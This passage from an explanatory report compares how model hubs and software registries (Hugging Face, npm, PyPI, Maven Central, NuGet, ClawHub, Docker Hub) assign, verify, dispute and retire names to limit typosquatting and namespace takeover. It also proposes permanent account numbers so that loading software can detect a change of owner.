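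When the hub shows a repository in search results or on the trending list, it has more information about the repository and milder options than refusing it. Socket's package pages link to the package a user may have meant and show both packages' weekly downloads. A hub could similarly add a line such as "OpenAI publishes a model with this name" and link to that model. The line would also be true and harmless on an honest quantizer's page, so the hub wouldn't have to decide who is honest. On Open-OSS/privacy-filter, it would have reached people before they ran the script.

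A check at download can use the list of models the user already trusts, which the hub doesn't have. Suppose a clinic adds 20 models a year, and its software compares each new name with the accounts it has used before. If the clinic had used DentalAI, the software could easily flag DentalAI-org. Even with a 1% false-alarm rate, the clinic would get about one false warning every five years, so its staff would have no reason to ignore a warning.

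When a name looks suspicious, the software should stop and wait for someone to confirm it instead of printing a warning, because nobody is watching when a server loads a model unattended. It also has to check more than the spelling, because a stranger who takes over an abandoned account has exactly the name that users trust.

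## How should a hub assign, verify and retire names?

Detectors raise too many false alarms for a hub to rely on catching bad names after they appear, but it can also set rules that prevent some of them from appearing. These rules must cover who may register a name, how owners prove their identity, who wins a dispute, and what happens to a name when its owner gives it up. Software registries have dealt with these questions for longer than model hubs, and their answers differ a lot.

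### Who may register a name?

Most sites give an available name to whoever asks first, but some registries refuse certain requests. On npm, each user and organization controls a scope, a prefix such as @dentalai/ that nobody else can publish under. Model hubs already work this way, since only DentalAI can upload to DentalAI/toothfAIry. But a scope doesn't stop a stranger from registering a similar name such as DentalAI-org.

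npm refuses a new unscoped package if its name differs from an existing one only in punctuation. PyPI ignores both punctuation and capitalization, and also treats 1, l and i as the same character, and 0 and o as the same character. If a model hub applied PyPI's rule to account names, it would refuse metallama, deepseek-al and 0penai.

It would also refuse many harmless usernames. The rule treats "ali" and "all" as the same name, and Hugging Face has more than 18 million users, according to NVIDIA. A hub could avoid most of these refusals by comparing new names only with the names of accounts whose models people use.

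The .NET registry NuGet lets an owner apply to reserve a package name prefix. Its staff consider whether the prefix clearly identifies the applicant and whether it is too common a word to give to one owner. Once they approve it, nobody else can publish a new package whose name starts with the prefix without the owner's permission. Other people's existing packages stay up, but only the owner's get a check mark.

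PEP 752, a proposal from 2024, would bring similar prefixes to PyPI for organizations. It was still a draft in 2025.

A model hub that reserved the "amazon-" prefix would block amazon-aws, which a spelling comparison misses. The "meta-" prefix is harder to reserve, because a group that does meta-analysis has a fair claim to a name like meta-analysis-lab. Neither reserved prefixes nor spelling comparisons would have stopped Open-OSS. No company owns the word "open", so registration rules can't do much about names that are merely plausible.

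### ClawHub had the rule but didn't enforce it

ClawHub, a registry of add-ons for the open-source AI agent OpenClaw, opened long after npm had shown how scopes should work, and it adopted the same style of name. OpenClaw's *Org and Namespace Claims* requires a plugin called @example-org/example-plugin to come from the account example-org.

In June 2026, the security company Manifold Security found 23 plugins in the project's own scopes, @openclaw and @clawhub, that belonged to unrelated accounts. *Scope Squatting on ClawHub Exposes AI Supply Chain Risks* (Underhill, 2026) reports that the catalog had 1,508 plugins, 557 of them with a scope. So about 4% of the scoped plugins were squatting on an official name. Manifold counted only plugins in those two scopes, and the total for other companies' names is unknown.

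All 23 ClawHub plugins ran code inside the user's agent. Some could make payments or run git commands on the user's machine, according to HEAL Security's *23 ClawHub Plugins Abuse Official Org Scopes*. ClawHub's scanner marked six as suspicious and passed the other 17, including @openclaw/security-gate, which was supposed to review security. Manifold read all 23 and found nothing malicious, so the scanner may have been right about the code, but it didn't check who owned the names.

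The publishers may not have meant to deceive anyone. Two of the 15 accounts had published ten of the plugins, and names such as @openclaw/zulip suggest that some publishers thought the scope showed which agent a plugin worked with. Users would still have had good reason to think that OpenClaw had written the plugins, and any of the accounts could have added malware in a later update.

ClawHub had not reserved its official scopes across all the plugins already on its site, according to Help Net Security's *23 ClawHub plugins squatting official scopes expose AI registry security gaps*. Comparing a scope with the uploader's account is about the simplest check a registry can make, but a check at upload doesn't catch older names. NuGet has the same problem with old packages under a new prefix, and withholds the check mark from them.

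Manifold reported the plugins on 17 June. By 19 June, ClawHub had removed all 23 from its listings and set up a process for disputed names. ClawHub responded quickly, but users can't rely on a site's written rules alone to judge whether a name is safe.

### How can an owner prove who they are?

Maven Central, the main registry for Java, asks for proof before anyone can publish. Its names begin with an internet domain written backwards. If DentalAI owned dentalai.com, it would get its Java namespace like this:

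1. DentalAI asks for the namespace com.dentalai.
2. Sonatype, the company that runs Maven Central, gives it a verification key.
3. DentalAI adds the key to the domain's DNS records, the public settings that tell other computers where to find its website and mail server. Only someone who controls the domain can do this.
4. An automated system looks for the key at exactly dentalai.com. A key at a subdomain doesn't count.
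5. DentalAI can now publish under com.dentalai and anything below it, such as com.dentalai.xray.

A publisher without a domain can use a GitHub account instead and gets a name of the form io.github.username.

Sonatype explains that tying namespaces to domain ownership is meant to keep strangers from publishing as org.apache or com.google. This works well because an impostor would need Google's domain to publish as com.google, and the registry doesn't have to judge which spellings are close enough to refuse.

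Maven Central's domain check covers only the first half of a package name, so the claim "No typosquatting allowed" in Sonatype's *Maven Central Repository* is too strong. In 2021, Sonatype removed a malicious package called maven-compiler-plugin, the name of a genuine Apache plugin. According to Sonatype, the publisher had put it under com.github.codingandcoding, and so didn't need Apache's domain. The publisher of Open-OSS/privacy-filter used the same trick on a model hub. Domain proof helps careful readers identify a publisher, but it doesn't help people who look only at the second half of the name.

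Other sites let anyone publish and make identity verification optional. Docker Hub, where people share packaged programs, gives a badge to companies that join its commercial verified publisher program. Publishers on the Snap Store, an app store for Linux, can apply for verification in a public forum. According to Snapcraft's *Verified Accounts*, they list their apps and give their institution, their role there and a group email address.

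The Snap Store's tick is meant to show both who made an app and that the app is of high quality. Combining the two is a mistake, because a publisher's application for the tick mostly provides evidence of identity. Google's "verified" mark in Model Garden, which certified only that a model could be deployed, caused similar confusion.

### What Hugging Face's verified mark shows

Hugging Face requires accurate account details and prohibits misleading content, but it asks for no proof when someone creates an organization.

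An organization on a paid Hugging Face Team or Enterprise plan can get a verified badge by verifying an email domain. According to text quoted in the forum thread *Access control for organization with verified name*, the administrator enters the domain in the settings and must have an email address that matches it. The documentation leaves unclear whether the organization must also turn on a setting that makes administrators approve new members with matching addresses, because it mentions the badge in its description of that setting.

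The badge therefore seems to mean that an administrator could receive email at a certain domain. This is weaker than Maven Central's proof, because thousands of employees may have a mailbox at a large company, while only a few can edit its DNS records. A team could get a badge for an organization that head office doesn't know about. The badge also doesn't mean that Hugging Face has checked the models.

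An impostor could buy a domain that resembles a developer's, pay for a plan and apparently qualify for a badge. A badge that displayed the domain and the date of the check would help, because visitors could compare the domain with the developer's website. GitHub also ties its "Verified" badge to domains that an organization has shown it owns, according to GitHub's *Verifying or approving a domain for your organization*.

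Users learn even less from a missing badge than from a badge, because many honest publishers don't pay for a plan. An organization without a badge could be a university group or an attacker. If Hugging Face offered the same check for free, more honest publishers would have the badge, and users would have more reason to suspect an organization without one.

Setting an email domain also allows any user with a matching address to join the organization, according to Hugging Face's *Managing organizations*. This saves a company from inviting employees one by one, but a stranger who bought the domain after it expired could perhaps join too. The damage they could do would depend on the permissions that new members get. The approval setting keeps the stranger out as long as an administrator is still active and refuses the request, but an account that a developer has kept only to protect its name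 may have no active administrator.

### Should every publisher have to prove an identity?

Identity checks would make attacks harder. The Qwen2 miners came from seven accounts, and the attacker could replace deleted accounts for free. If each account had required an identity document or a company domain, the attacker would have had to steal or buy seven identities.

But the hub depends on people who might be unable or unwilling to pass such a check. Many quantizers publish under pseudonyms, and their users judge them by their past work. A student may have no domain, and a researcher may have good reasons not to give a website a copy of their passport. Determined attackers would also get around the rule by hijacking accounts that had already passed.

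The workload is another reason not to check everyone. At five minutes per person, checking Hugging Face's 18 million users would take 1.5 million hours, or a year's work for about 750 people. According to NVIDIA, more than 200,000 companies are on the site. Even if all of them asked for a badge, checking them by hand would take about 17,000 hours, and an automated domain check would take far less time.

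It makes more sense to ask for proof only from accounts that claim to be a particular company. Someone who registers amazon-aws is making such a claim, and a domain check can settle it in minutes. Until the account passes, the hub could let it publish but keep it off the trending list. The hub can leave an account like bartowski alone, because its owner isn't claiming to be anyone else.

### When the domain expires

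A domain is rented, so proof of owning one can go out of date. Scalar's *Java and Kotlin (Maven Central)* describes Maven Central's domain check as a one-time step, which raises the question of what happens if someone else later acquires the domain.

In 2024, Oversecured, a company that tests mobile apps for security flaws, argued that expired domains were a serious weakness. In an attack it called MavenGate, someone buys the expired domain of an abandoned Java library and uses it to claim the library's namespace. Oversecured estimated that attackers could intercept more than 18% of dependencies, the outside packages that a program relies on.

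Maven Central's operators disagreed with much of this. They said their checks already prevented most of the attacks, particularly against namespaces that somebody had registered. They still marked the domains on Oversecured's list for extra scrutiny, in case the publicity prompted attacks. The list seems to have included at least one domain by mistake. So 18% is better read as the share of dependencies tied to a lapsed domain than as the share an attacker could have taken over on Maven Central.

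The disagreement suggests that hubs should accept proof of domain ownership for opening a new namespace but not for taking over one that already has an owner. A stranger who buys dentalai.com in 2030 would then have to persuade a person, not just pass an automated check.

A strict domain rule can also shut out the rightful maintainers. GraphFrames, a library for analyzing networks of data, had used the name org.graphframes for nearly ten years when new maintainers tried to publish it on Maven Central. They didn't control graphframes.org and couldn't get it. They pointed to the project's users and its many tutorials, but Maven Central refused to let them register the namespace without the domain. They could have used io.github.graphframes, but every user would then have had to change the name in their code.

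Maven Central was probably right to refuse, even though the outcome was bad for GraphFrames. A hijacker can also point to a library's history and tutorials. A project's maintainers have better evidence, such as control of its source repository, but somebody has to assess it.

A GitHub account is no safer as proof, because a stranger who registers a deleted username can pass the same check. A hub that accepts GitHub accounts should record each account's permanent ID number along with its username.

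A hub can catch expired domains early by checking them repeatedly, as PyPI now does for the domains in its users' email addresses. When the domain behind a badge expires, the hub should remove the badge but leave the models up. Programs that load the models then keep working, and the owner can restore the badge after renewing the domain.

### Who wins a dispute?

PyPI has the most detailed public rules for disputed names, in a document called PEP 541. It treats a project as abandoned only if all of these are true:

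- PyPI's staff can't reach the owner. They try at least three times and stop after six weeks.
- The project has had no release in the past year.
- The owner shows no activity on the project's home page, or there is no home page.

Someone who wants to continue an abandoned project must show that they have tried to contact the owner themselves and have already improved their own copy, and must explain why a different name wouldn't do. If someone wants the name for an unrelated project, the download figures must indicate that nobody uses the old project.

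The last condition matters most for security. Giving a name to a new owner also gives them the old owner's users, so a transfer that staff approve in a dispute can have the same result as namespace reuse. Download counts are a poor test of use on a model hub, because mirrors and scanners request everything. The rules also take a lot of work to apply, and requests to PyPI have sometimes waited many months.

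ClawHub's newer process handles similar claims with fewer fixed conditions. A claimant can offer as evidence a project's history on GitHub, official documentation that mentions the name, proof of a domain, a trademark, or control of the same name on another registry. OpenClaw says staff weigh this against existing use, security risk and the effect on users. Staff can transfer, rename or hide the disputed item, add a redirect, or decline the request.

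Control of a name elsewhere is the weakest of these kinds of evidence, because a squatter can register the same name on several registries and use each registration to support the next claim. It should count only if it began long before the dispute. ClawHub also accepts claims against owners who are inactive or unreachable, but it doesn't define either term. PyPI's six-week period may be arbitrary, but at least an honest owner knows how long they can be away without risking the name.

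Hugging Face doesn't seem to have a public process for names. Users can report a repository as an ethical issue, a legal issue, not working or "other", and the report opens a public discussion, according to Hugging Face's *Moderation*. The discussion can warn other visitors, but it also alerts the attacker. Users can't report a squatter this way if the squatter has registered a company's name but uploaded nothing, because there is no repository to report.

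Companies can also complain that content infringes their intellectual property. If the other side sends a valid counter-notice, the company has 14 US business days to take legal action, according to ConductAtlas, an archive of online service policies. That is a long time, because malware can reach the top of the trending list in under a day.

Staff settle some naming conflicts by hand. The user MaxwellMeyer had renamed a personal account to PramaLLC and then needed that name for a company's organization. A user and an organization cannot have the same name, and the user had already used the one permitted rename. A staff member renamed the personal account and told the user to rename the organization. Between the two renames, PramaLLC seems to have been free for anyone to register. Nobody took it, but a hub should transfer such names in one step.

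The owner of the DZER-Studios organization emailed Hugging Face in June 2026 to ask for a new name and reported hearing nothing for a long time, according to *How to change your username*.

### How the sites compare

| Site | Who can use a new name | Proof of identity | What happens to a name given up |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Maven Central | Whoever controls the matching domain or GitHub account | Required | Published files stay, so deletion doesn't free names |
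| NuGet | Anyone, except under reserved prefixes | Check mark for a reserved prefix | Owners can hide packages but not delete them |
| npm | Anyone, unless the name is too similar; scopes belong to their owners | None beyond the scope | Free again after 24 hours, if npm allows the deletion |
| PyPI | Anyone, unless the name is too similar | Staff approve organizations | Free at once |
| Docker Hub | Anyone | Badge for approved companies | Nobody can reuse a deactivated account's name |
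| Hugging Face | Anyone | Badge for a verified email domain, on paid plans | No published rule |
| ModelScope | Anyone | None found | None found |
| Ollama's library | Anyone, under their own account; Ollama picks the models with short names | None found | None found |
| Kaggle | Anyone, under their own account | None found | None found |

A site marked "None found" may still have an unpublished rule that its staff apply, as Hugging Face says it does for popular names.

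Ollama and Docker Hub both reserve short names, which don't include an owner, for items they choose themselves. This keeps lookalikes out of the most popular names, but the site must then choose the right files, and Ollama's deepseek-r1 showed that users can still misunderstand what they are getting.

New ownership could change Hugging Face's rules. On 3 September 2026, NVIDIA announced that it had agreed to buy the company for $12.9 billion and said the hub would remain open to everyone. There is no sign yet that the purchase has closed or changed any rule about names. The hub's content policy was still dated April 2025 when ConductAtlas last captured it, on 21 October.

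NVIDIA also publishes models on the hub. If a dispute involved a competitor's name, written rules would protect both sides better than staff decisions.

### Should a hub ever release a name?

The simplest defence against namespace reuse is Docker Hub's rule that nobody can take the name of an account that no longer exists. Old references then fail instead of resolving to a new owner's content. Unlike GitHub's traffic threshold, this rule doesn't require the hub to estimate who still depends on the name.

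A list of retired names takes little storage, so the main burden of retiring them falls on people. Even if Hugging Face had to retire all 3.27 million of its model names, the list would take up about 130 megabytes at 40 characters per name.

An owner may delete an account by mistake or change their mind afterwards. A hub can allow for this by keeping the name for its former owner, who then has to prove who they are. A reset email isn't enough proof, as the attack on ctx showed. A recovery code issued when the account is deleted would be safer. For established accounts, the hub could also wait a month and write to all the old members before restoring anything.

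If a hub retired every deleted name permanently, a vandal could register a thousand promising names and delete them so that nobody else could use them. To limit this, the hub could release any name whose account never had a public model, because hardly anyone can depend on such a name. Code that mentions a folder such as `checkpoints` is an exception, but a hub can block the obvious folder names separately. A vandal could still upload an empty model to each account, but that would take more work and leave more evidence.

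Even without a retirement rule, a squatter can already register a name and hoard it for years for free. Taking names away from inactive accounts would free some of them, but it would also put honest developers like Runway, who keep an account to protect their old users, at risk of losing their names. When an inactive account hosts a widely used model, leaving the name with that account does more good than giving it to someone new.

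A waiting period before a deleted name can be reused offers limited protection, because an attacker can wait it out while people and tools keep using the old name. npm's 24-hour wait is enough to prevent a quick swap, but people still tried to download Runway's model a year after it disappeared, and IntelliJ recommended a deleted Python package for five years.

Hubs would do better to treat the account and its models separately. Suppose a dental company unrelated to the old DentalAI holds a trademark on the name. After checking the claim, staff could give the company the account but keep toothfAIry and every other old model name blocked. The company could then publish under its own brand, and a clinic's old script would get an error. The company would lose a few names that it has no good reason to want. If a new owner is continuing toothfAIry, staff could unblock that name after a stricter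 review.

This wouldn't protect people who browse the page and assume the new DentalAI is the old one. The hub could inform them with a line on the profile, such as "This name belonged to a different account until March 2026."

Hubs also can't retire names they don't control, such as those of external storage buckets. Checkmarx describes how attackers compromised the npm package bignum without taking over the package's own name. They took over an abandoned storage bucket from which it fetched files.

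### Could programs check an account number as well as a name?

A model hub could number its repositories and accounts permanently, as GitHub does. The software would store both numbers the first time a clinic loads toothfAIry and compare them at each later load. If the numbers survived renames and transfers, the clinic's program could tell most of the important cases apart:

| What happened | Repository number | Owner's number | Sensible response |
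| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DentalAI uploaded a new version | Same | Same | Load it |
| DentalAI renamed its account | Same | Same | Load it and report the new name |
| DentalAI transferred the model to Dentalligence | Same | Different | Ask a person |
| DentalAI deleted the repository and made a new one | Different | Same | Ask a person |
| A stranger took over the name | Different | Different | Stop |
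| An attacker stole DentalAI's token | Same | Same | No warning |

Neither a name nor a redirect can reveal the case in the fifth row. The number protects against fewer attacks than a pinned commit hash, but a clinic that relied on it would get DentalAI's fixes automatically until the publisher changed.

PyPI already does this in one place, trusted publishing from GitHub. When a project sets it up, PyPI records the GitHub account's ID number as well as its name, so a stranger who later registers the name can't publish. Hugging Face's API returns an internal identifier for each model, but Hugging Face doesn't seem to promise that the identifier is permanent, and the usual loading functions don't check it.

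The check is weak at the first load. If the clinic starts with a lookalike name, or an abandoned one that a stranger has already taken, its software will record the stranger's number. Developers could publish their number on their own websites, and tutorials could include it in their sample code. People already copy such code, so nobody would have to remember the number.

False alarms would be rare, since most models never change owners. But when a server restarts at night, nobody is there to review a transfer, so its operator would have to decide in advance whether a transfer should stop it. Stopping is probably right for a dental clinic, though a hobbyist may prefer a warning.
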